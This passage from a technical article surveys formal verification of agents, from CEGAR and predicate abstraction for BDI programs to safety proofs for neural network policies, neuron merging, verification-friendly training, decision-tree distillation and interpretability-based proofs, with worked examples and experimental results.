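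No published tool appears to run a complete CEGAR loop on a BDI language. The nearest work is on other agent and rule languages. *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction* (Mo, Li and Liu, 2016) uses predicate abstraction to find loop invariants for programs in Golog, a language in which a programmer describes the effects of actions in logic and combines the actions into a program. Golog programs have tests and loops like ordinary software, but basic Golog has no intention stacks.

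In answer-set programming, programs are written as logical rules, and a solver finds the sets of facts that match them. In *Omission-Based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (2018), Saribatur and Eiter simplify such rules by leaving out chosen facts, so that every original solution keeps a counterpart. If a solution of the simplified rules is spurious, their method looks for facts that it should not have left out and restores them. This closely resembles CEGAR, and Saribatur and Eiter have also used this kind of abstraction to reason about agents' policies. However, the method leaves out and restores whole facts, and does not discover new relations such as b ≥ d.

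For a BDI program, the first predicates could come from the property and from the conditions of the plan rules. This might greatly reduce the number of belief combinations to check for the rescue robot, which has a belief for each square that it has searched and found empty. These beliefs allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations on a 3 × 3 grid and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on a 10 × 10 grid. Dennis and colleagues checked that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the whole area is empty. AJPF's property language cannot express "every square", so a property about all squares has to be written as a list of cases for one particular grid.

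A predicate abstraction could use three statements about the robot's beliefs: it can leave, it has found someone, and every square is empty. These give at most eight abstract states, whatever the size of the grid. Suppose one of the last two statements must be true when the robot concludes that it can leave, and the robot never withdraws a belief that makes either of them true. Then no step leads to the one bad abstract state, in which the first statement is true and the others are false, and this proof covers every grid.

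The satellites' running system already contains part of this abstraction. A component between the sensors and the agent turns measurements such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken". Programmers chose these predicates, and the verification team read the agent's possible inputs from that component's code. A refinement tool could start from the same predicates. It could add predicates about the exact pressure to its proof, but this would not help an agent that decides badly because it never receives the exact pressure.

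The solver would have to reason about beliefs that refer to objects, such as "square (2, 1) is empty". When it proves that a spurious path on the small grid is impossible, it might return nine separate facts, one for each square, instead of a general statement about every square. The nine facts are a valid interpolant, but they are useless on a larger grid, just as b ≥ 99 was too specific for the delivery robot. The solver may fail to find the general statement because no algorithm can decide all formulas that contain "every".

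Many agent languages also treat a statement as false if the agent cannot derive it from its beliefs. The solver then needs a definition of exactly when each derived belief holds. For example, it can define "the area is empty" as "every square is empty". A rule that refers to itself is harder to turn into a definition. If a room counts as reachable when it is next to a reachable room, no single formula of first-order logic defines reachability for buildings of every size.

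### Stacks, failures and the order of rules

An abstract model also has to represent the agent's intentions. Suppose a plan for delivering mail and a plan for returning to base both call a plan for using the lift. When the lift plan ends, the intention stack determines which plan continues. A model without the stack would let the robot take the lift for a delivery and then continue the plan for returning to base, which would produce false alarms.

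SLAM faces a similar problem with procedure calls, and its Boolean programs keep the call stack. An algorithm can determine whether a program with a fixed number of Boolean variables and one stack can reach an error, even if the stack can grow without limit. But a BDI agent may have several intentions at once, each with its own stack, and switch between them while they all read and change the same beliefs. Two such stacks can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for every agent whether it can reach an error, even if the agent has only a few Boolean beliefs.

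Some restrictions avoid this problem. If no plan can call itself, directly or through other plans, each stack has a maximum height. A tool can also limit how often the agent switches between intentions, although it might then miss errors that need more switches. Some programs restrict switching themselves. For example, the cruise-control agent locks an intention while it changes lane so that no other plan can interfere.

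To handle failures, the agent also has to remember which plans it has already tried. A first abstraction could leave out this record. In the 62-action program, that would reduce the 364 situations to 62, one for each action. The abstract agent could then keep retrying a failed plan, which a real agent that keeps the record cannot do.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a robot never tries a broken lift twice for the same goal. The abstract model contains a path on which the lift plan fails and the robot chooses it again. The replay shows this path is spurious, because the robot's only remaining plan is to use the ramp. Refinement adds the predicate "the lift plan has already failed for this goal" but no such record for any other goal. CEGAR could probably help most with Winikoff and Cranefield's path counts here, since a given property is likely to depend on only a few of these records.

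Platforms also differ in how they choose among applicable plans. Xu and colleagues point out that AJPF's language Gwendolen always takes the first one in the program, although the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any of them. The difference can decide whether a program is safe. Consider a version of the delivery robot with these rules, in this order:

1. If d > 0 and b ≤ d + 1, move one step towards the charger.
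2. If d = 0 and b < 100, charge.
3. Move one step away from the charger.

If the agent always takes the first applicable rule, the robot behaves safely, because it moves away only when neither of the other rules applies. If the agent may take any applicable rule, the robot can move away at (50, 50) and reach (49, 51), from which it cannot get home. A safety proof that relies on the order of the rules therefore does not hold on a platform that may take any applicable rule. A proof that covers every choice of applicable rule holds on both kinds of platform, because always taking the first is one of those choices.

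An abstract model can reflect the order of the rules only if it has the right predicates. It can exclude the third rule in an abstract state only if one of the first two applies in every real state that the abstract state represents. Otherwise it must keep the third rule as a possibility, and refinement may need to add the conditions of earlier rules as predicates to rule out false alarms about later ones.

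### How modular are BDI programs?

Using a separate abstraction for each module would keep the number of predicates small in each part of the search. A natural module would be a capability, such as navigation or mail delivery, with its plans and the beliefs they use. But capabilities often share beliefs, which makes it difficult to abstract them separately.

Suppose navigation and delivery both use the belief "my destination". Navigation sets it to the charger when the battery is low, and delivery sets it to the next mailbox. A tool that abstracts navigation alone has to assume that the destination can change at any moment. It will find a path on which the robot turns back for the charger, receives a new destination and runs out of power. This is a false alarm if delivery changes the destination only when the battery is not low. The tool needs a fact like that about delivery to remove the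 false alarm by assume-guarantee reasoning.

Such facts are easier to find if the program makes its structure explicit, and most BDI languages do little to encourage this. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual plan library as just a collection of plans. If a cleaning robot should react to a low battery differently depending on its current task, the programmer has to write separate plans for these reactions, and nothing in the code connects them to the task.

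Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan should serve an explicit goal and be able to contain its own subplans and reactions, which apply only while the agent pursues that goal. They have added this to two BDI languages, Jason and ASTRA. An abstraction tool could treat such a plan as a module and ignore its subplans and reactions whenever the goal is inactive. However, all plans still share one belief base, and the proposal does not limit which beliefs a plan can change. The agent passes each change to every intention with a matching reaction.

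There seems to be no survey of how modular BDI programs are in practice. One example, the Daimler system, had about 60 goals, 85 plans and 100 variables for use in the plans' conditions. Its developers, quoted by Winikoff and Cranefield, report that changing a variable that appears in many conditions could affect a large part of the process. Some plans also switched goals on or off elsewhere in the program, creating connections that did not appear in the tree of goals. The developers found it hard to choose conditions that worked in all ten of their test scenarios, and they recommended keeping variables local to a plan wherever possible.

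In a program like this, abstractions of single modules would raise many false alarms, and refinement might eventually add most of the shared variables to every module. The method is more likely to succeed in systems like the satellites, where each agent has its own beliefs and the others can affect it only by sending one of a few messages.

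## What happens when the decision rules are a neural network?

For a BDI program, a tool can take its first predicates from conditions that a programmer wrote, but a neural network contains no such conditions. Suppose a trained network replaces the delivery robot's three rules. The network takes b and d as inputs and scores each action, and the robot takes the available action with the highest score. OUT is available only if b > 0, HOME only if b > 0 and d > 0, and CHARGE only if d = 0.

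The predicate b ≥ d can still prove the robot safe if an engineer supplies it. HOME and CHARGE preserve it whatever the network does, but OUT preserves it only if b ≥ d + 2. A solver therefore has to show that the network never picks OUT when d ≤ b ≤ d + 1.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this a step-wise check because it concerns a single decision. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the solver looks for an input that produces a forbidden output. The check needs no model of the robot's surroundings. The problem is NP-hard, but the tools for it are the most mature in the field.

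The robot may be safe even if the solver finds a violation. Suppose the network picks OUT at (41, 40), which would take the robot to (40, 41), too far to get home. OUT leaves the sum b + d unchanged, HOME lowers it by 2, and CHARGE resets it to 100. The sum is therefore always even, so the robot can never be at (41, 40). To rule out this state, a tool has to consider sequences of decisions, which requires a model of what each action does.

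When the state has only two numbers, an engineer could avoid the problem by running the network from (100, 0) and following its single path until a state repeats. That becomes impractical when there are many variables and start states, or when actions can have several outcomes.

### Abstracting only the steps the policy takes

In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced a method for such cases. Ordinary predicate abstraction would include every available action, so the abstract robot could always drive until its battery was empty. Policy predicate abstraction includes only the steps that the given policy would take. If π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s, there is an abstract transition from group g₁ to group g₂ if and only if

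there are states s₁ in g₁ and s₂ in g₂ such that action a leads from s₁ to s₂ and π(s₁) = a.

The last condition is the only addition to the usual definition. The result over-approximates what the system does under this policy, so if no bad group is reachable, the policy is safe. The proof applies only to this network and these start states.

For each possible abstract transition, the tool has to use a solver to check whether such a pair of states exists, and the query now includes the whole network. These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

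A tiny network that works for the robot has one hidden neuron, h = max(b − d − 1, 0). Its score for OUT is h, and its scores for HOME and CHARGE are always 0.5. To find out whether OUT can lead from the group where b ≥ d to the group where b < d, the solver has to satisfy all of these at once:

- b ≥ d and b > 0 (the robot is in the first group and OUT is available)
- b − 1 < d + 1 (the step ends in the second group)
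- h = max(b − d − 1, 0) and h > 0.5 (the network picks OUT)

The solver checks two cases. If the neuron outputs 0, then h > 0.5 is false. If it outputs b − d − 1, then b − d must be more than 1.5 and less than 2, which is impossible for whole numbers. The abstract model therefore has no such transition, and the robot is safe.

Each neuron doubles the number of combinations of cases, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸). Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the queries still take a lot of computation. General-purpose SMT solvers were far too slow, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, a solver specialized for neural networks.

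Marabou treats the variables in these queries as real numbers, so for the tiny network it might return b = 41.75 and d = 40. The tool then splits the query into one with b ≤ 41 and one with b ≥ 42, and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or shows that there is none. If Marabou finds no real-number solution, the tool doesn't need to split the query.

Bounded model checking is an alternative that checks directly whether the policy can reach a bad state within a given number of steps. Its query needs a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 experiments, it never got beyond seven steps within the 12-hour limit, except on a small racing task. Policy predicate abstraction needs many more queries, but each contains only one copy of the network.

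The computing time depends heavily on the predicates, which the researchers still chose by hand in 2022. With few predicates, each abstract state covers a wide range of inputs, so most neurons could fall into either case and each query is slow. With many predicates, the queries are easier but the number of abstract states grows rapidly. The method worked best between these extremes. With enough predicates, it was sometimes faster than abstracting the system without a policy, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states.

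### False alarms caused by the policy

The next step was to find the predicates automatically, which *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) does with a CEGAR loop for policies. When the tool finds an abstract path to a bad state, it first ignores the network and checks whether the system could reach a bad state by the same sequence of actions. If it could not, the path is an ordinary false alarm, and the tool adds weakest preconditions as predicates. Otherwise the solver returns one real path, and the tool runs the network on each state along it. If the network picks the path's next action every time, the path is a real failure.

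If the network picks a different action in some state, the result is a new kind of false alarm, in which the system could take the step but the policy would not choose it.

Suppose the robot's network behaves like the tiny one above, except that it also picks OUT at (41, 40). With the predicates b = 0, d = 0 and b ≥ d, the abstract model now has a transition from b ≥ d to b < d. The transition's witness is (41, 40), the state that makes it possible. One abstract path takes the robot 51 steps out and 49 steps back. These moves are physically possible and would strand the robot at (0, 2). But after 50 steps out, the robot is at (50, 50), where the network picks HOME. The abstract path exists only because the abstraction groups (50, 50) with (41, 40).

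The ideal predicate would describe the boundary between the states where the network picks OUT and those where it doesn't. That boundary can have a very complicated shape, so Vinzent and colleagues use simple limits on single variables instead. They compare two methods:

- Witness splitting separates the state on the path from the witness. For (50, 50) and (41, 40), it adds b > 41 and d > 40.
- Concretization exclusion separates the state on the path from every other state. For (50, 50), it adds b ≤ 49, b ≥ 51, d ≤ 49 and d ≥ 51.

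The tool also carries the new conditions back along the path, so the abstract model can track them from the start. For example, before the last of the 50 steps out, b > 41 becomes b > 42 and d > 40 becomes d > 39. Over the whole path, witness splitting would produce about 90 different predicates from this one false alarm.

Even then, (40, 40) would remain in the same group as the witness, because it satisfies neither b > 41 nor d > 40. The robot passes through (40, 40) on its way home, so another false alarm could follow. Limits on single variables work poorly here because the network's choice depends mainly on the difference between b and d.

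The loop still always ends, because every refinement splits a group, as in ordinary CEGAR on a finite system. This holds even though the tool tests only one real path in each round. Another path with the same actions might be a real failure, but checking all such paths at once would again require a copy of the network for every step. If the tool misses a real failure, it eventually finds it, because each refinement excludes only the tested path and the abstract model keeps a path for any real failure.

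### An experiment with 27 policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of planning problem. In the first, the policy stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the second, it solves an eight-tile sliding puzzle and must keep the tiles out of certain positions. In the third, it drives a truck and must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. In the block and puzzle tasks, a move can fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Only some of the policies take these costs into account.

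The experiment covered 27 task-policy pairs. Every network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The best version, which used witness splitting, proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. Concretization exclusion was often faster on easy cases but solved three fewer overall.

The researchers also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a widely used model checker, and tried several of its methods. None proved any policy safe. nuXmv did find failures in the six unsafe policies, and on three of them it was faster than the new tool. These failures were easy to find because the paths to them were at most four steps long. nuXmv was not designed for neural networks, so the comparison mainly shows that a tool needs specialized support for them.

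The time to a proof grew quickly with both the number of blocks and the width of the network. For the policies that ignore costs, the times in seconds were:

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 blocks | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |

Taking costs into account made the proofs even harder. With four blocks and 64 neurons per layer, the proof time rose from 82 seconds to about seven hours. The practical limit was about 80 predicates, although two of the puzzle proofs needed more than 120.

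One of the most effective improvements was to first explore the abstract states that differ from the bad states on the fewest predicates, so the tool finds an abstract path to refine sooner. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer cases.

### Policies that are safe because they get stuck

In these experiments, the network could pick an unavailable action, and the run then stopped. A robot whose network picks CHARGE in the middle of a corridor would count as safe because it never moves again and its battery never runs out, but it would be no more useful than a robot that never leaves its charger.

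Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, removed this loophole by letting the policy choose only among available actions, as the delivery robot does. When they retested the same 27 policies, both puzzle policies that the 2023 experiment had proved safe turned out to be unsafe. The earlier proofs were correct, but they applied to policies that could avoid failure by getting stuck.

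The change complicates the queries. A query can now be satisfied either by OUT scoring higher than HOME or by HOME being unavailable. A straightforward version of the tool could handle only the smallest tasks. With better encodings, it proved 8 policies safe and 10 unsafe, and left 9 undecided. For six blocks and 16 neurons per layer, the proof took more than six hours, compared with under two minutes when the policy could pick any action.

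### Trying to choose better predicates

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable on which the two states differ, even those that don't affect the network's choice. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) describes a tool that tries to select only the relevant variables. It starts at the witness and moves some variables towards their values in the other state. If no such change can alter the network's choice, those variables are irrelevant and need no new predicate.

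In the robot example, the witness is (41, 40) and the other state is (50, 50). The tool can raise b from 41 to as much as 50 while d stays at 40, and the network still picks OUT. Raising d from 40 to 41 changes the choice to HOME. The tool would therefore add only d > 40.

Vinzent and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing variables and limits on 18 task-policy pairs, with ten runs for each. No method was clearly best. On nine of the pairs, choosing at random took about as long as the best method. The selective methods added fewer predicates after each false alarm caused by the policy, but they needed more rounds, and the total number of predicates was usually about the same. The researchers suspect that their test problems are too small to show a difference.

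### When failure is a matter of probability

If actions can go wrong by chance, it may be impossible to prove that an agent cannot fail. Suppose each of the robot's moves has a small probability of using two units of charge. A robot that turns back at the last moment could then be stranded, and the designer would want to know how likely this is.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to questions about probability. A policy is safe if, from every start state, the probability of reaching a bad state stays within a limit specified in the property. Where the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the tool assumes the worst one.

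A single path is usually too unlikely to exceed the limit, so a counterexample is a set of abstract paths from one abstract start state whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. It can be a false alarm for four reasons:

1. The system cannot follow one of the paths.
2. The system could follow a path, but the policy would pick a different action somewhere along it.
3. Each path is possible, but the system cannot follow enough of them from the same real start state.
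4. The system could follow enough paths from one start state, but under the policy they require different ones.

As an example of the third, suppose the limit is 0.1 and the robot may start with either 90 or 100 units of charge. There are two paths to failure, each with a probability of 0.06, one possible only from 90 and the other only from 100. An abstract model that merges the two start states gives a total of 0.12, which is above the limit, although the real probability from either state is 0.06. The tool removes such false alarms by adding predicates that separate the start states, in this case b ≤ 90.

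The tool can also narrow down the probability itself, starting from the range 0 to 1. Better abstractions lower the upper bound, and sets of real paths to failure raise the lower bound. The tool stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

The test problems were versions of the earlier ones in which chance affects safety. Blocks can drop onto the table, tiles can slip into an unsafe position, and a truck with more than one package can lose one. The analysis finished within 12 hours and 4 GB on 16 of the 32 combinations of task and policy. In ten of those 16, the probability of failure was at least 0.95 in the worst case. The other six were:

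| Task and policy | Neurons per layer | Probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2 h 6 min |
| 6 blocks, ignores costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 3 h 57 min |
| 4 blocks, considers costs | 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 s |
| 4 blocks, considers costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 19 min |

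Even the best of these policies can fail about one time in six, so the experiment shows that the tool can measure a risk, but not that it can confirm that a risk is very small. Of the 16 unfinished analyses, five narrowed the failure probability to a range less than 0.3 wide. Ten others, including all four for the truck, established only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

The main difficulty was often the number of paths. In eight cases, the tool had to collect more than 10,000 of them to reach the limit. Restricting the policy to available actions again made things harder, and the tool ran out of time or memory on 9 of the 13 policies with this restriction.

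For comparison, the researchers translated the networks for five established probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. The checkers ran out of time or memory on every task but one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new tool solved in under 80.

### Policies for continuous systems

The policies so far work with whole numbers, but many controllers deal with continuous quantities such as speeds, angles and distances. A similar method for these systems describes groups of states by template polyhedra. These are flat-sided regions, and a template fixes the directions the sides face.

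For a robot with continuous values of b and d, the simplest template gives rectangles, which limit b and d separately. Octagons can also limit b + d and b − d, so unlike rectangles they can express b ≥ d, which is the same as b − d ≥ 0. Choosing the template's directions is therefore much like choosing predicates.

*Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presented the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a continuous system safe for an unlimited time. The method constructs a region, the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant, that contains every state the system can reach and no unsafe state. No step from inside it leads out. Earlier methods covered only a limited time, which is of little use for a system that runs indefinitely.

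Bacci and Parker's *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied template polyhedra to policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For each region of states, their tool computes the lowest and highest probability of each action. If these are too far apart, it samples 1,000 states from the region and uses the results to decide where to split the region in two. The final model gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, but only for a limited number of steps.

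In one test, the policy had to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. For the larger of two sets of start states, an analysis using octagons proved in 33 minutes that the ball would not stop within 20 steps. With rectangles, the analysis took about as long but could only show that the probability of stopping was at most 0.63. A slower version, which did not merge regions inside ones it had already visited, lowered that bound to 0.006 but not to zero. As with b ≥ d, the proof depended on relating two variables, which rectangles cannot do.

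The other tests were harder. For a car following another one, the best bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 0.031, which took two and a half hours to compute. For a pendulum that the policy had to keep upright, the bound on the probability of failure within six steps was 0.057, which took a little over an hour. The tool typically could not check longer periods within three hours.

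### What these proofs require

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that policy predicate abstraction needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task. The solver needs every weight, so a customer who can use a policy only through a company's server cannot check it this way. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies.

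Some other methods only need to run the network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes one that queries the trained policy for its choices. This method has no limit on the number of steps, but it still requires a model of the environment. Mazouni and colleagues describe another method, which simulates many runs and gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

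The environment model has to include everything that can happen when the policy acts. For policy predicate abstraction, the model's variables must also be integers with fixed ranges, and simple linear formulas must describe when each action is available and what it does, such as "moving out uses one unit of charge." The tasks in the experiments had at most eight blocks or tiles, and the tool handles only feedforward ReLU networks.

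A delivery robot that steers by camera does not meet these requirements. Its network takes thousands of pixel values as inputs, and nobody can write a linear formula for how the picture changes when the robot moves. An engineer could still verify a small network that takes b and d as inputs and use a separate program to estimate them from the camera images. The proof would then assume that those estimates are correct.

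## Can a learned policy be given the structure that abstraction needs?

A trained network lacks both modules and readable conditions. Researchers have tried to make up for this by simplifying the network, training it in a form that suits verification, and looking for separable parts in existing networks.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply CEGAR to the network itself. They merge neurons to make a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays within a given upper limit for every permitted input, so does the original's.

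Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with one input x and two hidden neurons. One neuron computes max(10x, 0), the other computes max(x, 0), and the output is

N(x) = 3 · max(10x, 0) + 4 · max(x, 0).

The merged neuron gets the larger of the two incoming weights, which is 10, and the sum of the two outgoing weights, which is 7. The new output is

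N′(x) = 7 · max(10x, 0).

For x = 20, the original network gives 600 + 80 = 680 and the merged one gives 1,400. The merged output is never lower because the new neuron's value is at least as large as either old neuron's value, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs.

This works only if both neurons push the output in the same direction, so the tool first splits each neuron into up to four copies, according to whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising its value raises or lowers the final output. It merges only copies of the same kind in the same layer. If raising a copy's value lowers the output, the tool uses the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger. When it merges as much as possible, each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

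If the merged network violates the property on some input, the tool runs the original network on that input to check whether the counterexample is spurious. If it is, the tool splits off a neuron whose value and incoming weights changed a lot in the merging. In the worst case, it eventually undoes every merge.

Elboher and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs, such as the speeds of the two aircraft, and 300 hidden neurons. The researchers compared the solver Marabou with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query. One set of queries checked two properties on every network, and the other checked robustness, meaning that a small change in the inputs does not change the advice.

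| | Marabou alone | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties, solved out of 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Robustness, solved out of 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 15 s | 0.026 s |

Merging usually saved a lot of time, but it made 88 more robustness queries time out. It also didn't always make the network smaller. For the two properties, the final networks averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs), because the initial splitting can turn 300 hidden neurons into 1,200. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to check because many neurons remained merged.

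The method speeds up answering questions about a single decision, so it could help with policy predicate abstraction, which requires answering one for each possible abstract transition. A claim such as "HOME scores higher than OUT" fits the required form if the engineer adds a neuron that computes the difference between the scores. But merging doesn't produce predicates about the robot's state, so refinement still has to find them.

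### Changing the property as well

Merging can also waste time. In the two-neuron example, suppose the output must not exceed 800 when x is between 20 and 21. The original network satisfies this, since its highest output in that range is N(21) = 714. The merged network outputs at least 1,400, which raises a false alarm, and the only possible refinement restores the original network.

Cohen and colleagues' method, CEGARETTE, raises the limit to compensate for the merging. Over this range, the merged output is at least 1,400 and the original output is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The tool can therefore raise the limit by that amount, from 800 to 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the property holds.

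However, the tool had already calculated that the original output is at most 714, which is enough to prove the property. Whenever a raised limit leads to a proof, the calculated bounds are already enough. Let c be the original limit, u the calculated upper bound on the original output, and l the calculated lower bound on the merged output. The raised limit is c + l − u. The merged output is at least l, so it can stay within the raised limit only if u ≤ c, which already proves that the original network satisfies the property. Raising the limit can still save time by removing false alarms from the search for real violations.

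In tests on ACAS Xu and three networks that recognize handwritten digits, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries, while merging alone finished 1,618. On one of the digit networks it did worse, finishing 529 queries to merging's 595. The results depended heavily on how the tool calculated the bounds. On ACAS Xu, it finished 397 queries with the crudest method, the same number as merging alone, and 851 with a better one. No run used only the bounds, so the experiments don't show how much the merging contributed.

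### Training on abstract states

Another approach is to choose the abstraction before the policy exists. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, divides the state space into boxes, each with a range of values for every variable. The network receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so it must pick the same action everywhere in the box. If the delivery robot's boxes were ten units wide, the network would receive 40, 49, 30 and 39 at both (45, 32) and (41, 39).

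This makes the abstract model easy to build. The tool runs the network once for each box and calculates where the chosen action could lead. If the network picks OUT in this box, b ends up between 39 and 48 and d between 31 and 40. These ranges overlap four boxes, so the model gets a transition to each. No solver has to analyze individual neurons, so the size and type of the network hardly affect the check.

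Trainify repeats these steps:

1. Train the network on the current boxes.
2. Build the abstract model and check the properties.
3. If a property fails, split the boxes where it fails and return to step 1.

Unlike ordinary CEGAR, Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is spurious. Smaller boxes may remove a false alarm, and further training may correct a real failure. To limit the number of boxes, the tool splits them only along variables that appear in the property.

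Jin and colleagues tried this on six standard control problems, including driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Trainify proved the required property in all 16 combinations of network and property. For conventionally trained networks, the verification tool Verisig 2.0 proved eight of the 16, was inconclusive on two, and did not support the other six. Simulations found violations in three of the unproved cases.

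The loss in performance was small. In ten comparisons of average reward, the Trainify policies did slightly better in four, equally well in four and worse in two. Both worse results were on one problem, where the Trainify policies scored −29 and −27, compared with −26 and −24. Checking was not always faster, though. For one property of a small network, Trainify took 89 seconds, while Verisig took less than five.

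The method needs exact knowledge of how each action changes the state, and it handles only policies that always pick the same action in the same state. It also suits only systems with few variables, since ten ranges per variable give 10,000 boxes for four variables and 10²⁰ for twenty. Like rectangular templates, boxes cannot relate b to d. When the robot drives home from d = 39 to d = 38, it stays in the box for 30 to 39. In the abstract model, it could stay there until its battery is empty, so the tool would have to keep splitting boxes.

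The proof covers the network together with the step that converts each state into a box, so the deployed system has to include both. An existing network that takes exact states as inputs would have to be replaced.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

An engineer who already has a good network can try to copy, or distil, it into a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of simple tests. The engineer runs the network in many states, records its choices and fits a tree to them. For the delivery robot, the tree could be:

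- If b > 50, choose OUT.
- Otherwise, if d > 0, choose HOME.
- Otherwise, choose CHARGE.

In all 101 states that the robot can reach from (100, 0), this tree picks the same action as the one-neuron network that scores OUT with max(b − d − 1, 0).

The tree's tests, b > 50 and d > 0, can serve as predicates. Each abstract state then contains only states in which the tree picks the same action, so no false alarm can depend on an action that the policy would not take. Other false alarms remain, because (1, 1) and (1, 2) still share an abstract state.

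Adding b ≥ d is not enough to prove this tree safe, because OUT leads from (51, 51) to (50, 52), where b < d. The proof also needs b + d ≤ 100, which excludes (51, 51). If both conditions hold, they still hold after any action. Refinement still has to find such conditions, because the tree's tests describe only what the policy does.

A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. It can usually copy a network more closely than a single tree can, but its tests divide the states into many more regions. Using every test as a predicate could make the abstract model too large.

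How much performance a tree loses depends on the task. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced the distillation method VIPER and used it on a version of the video game Pong, a simpler toy version, and balancing a pole on a cart. In all three, the trees performed as well as the networks they copied, and the researchers proved that the tree for the toy game never loses. These policies took a few meaningful numbers as input. A tree that tested single pixels of a camera image would probably be enormous or much less accurate.

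A proof about the tree does not automatically apply to the network. If the robot started at (51, 51), the network would bring it home, but the tree would strand it. In other cases the network could be unsafe where the tree is safe. An engineer who wants to deploy the network would have to prove that both policies pick the same action in every reachable state, which again requires a tool that can analyse the network. It is simpler to deploy the tree and accept any loss in performance.

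### Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

Some researchers look for structure that training has already produced. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove how accurate a network is.

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single layer with one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each input and uses those weights to combine information from the inputs. They found that the head gives larger numbers much more weight and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

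There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can still test them all. Gross and colleagues compared this with proofs that use the explanation:

| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify those paths | about 2 million | 70.2% |

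The three paths determine which numbers get the most weight, what the head copies from them, and how the last number directly affects the output. Separating the paths makes it possible to prove that the network is right on any input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than testing every input.

The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about the remaining errors. They also consider some parts separately, which causes the same problem as in the car and traffic light example: each part's worst case may require a different input. Separating each number's average effect from the variation around it reduces this problem. Without this step, the 70% bound would be only 35%.

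In larger networks, such errors could build up from layer to layer. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful bound. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors in a real network stay small.

An accuracy bound is also weaker than a safety property. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows for wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and does not identify them. An agent might encounter one of those inputs often, or an attacker might look for one.

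### Do larger networks divide into parts?

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the original network with one shared list of features. If each neuron responded to only one feature at a time, a proof could treat the features separately.

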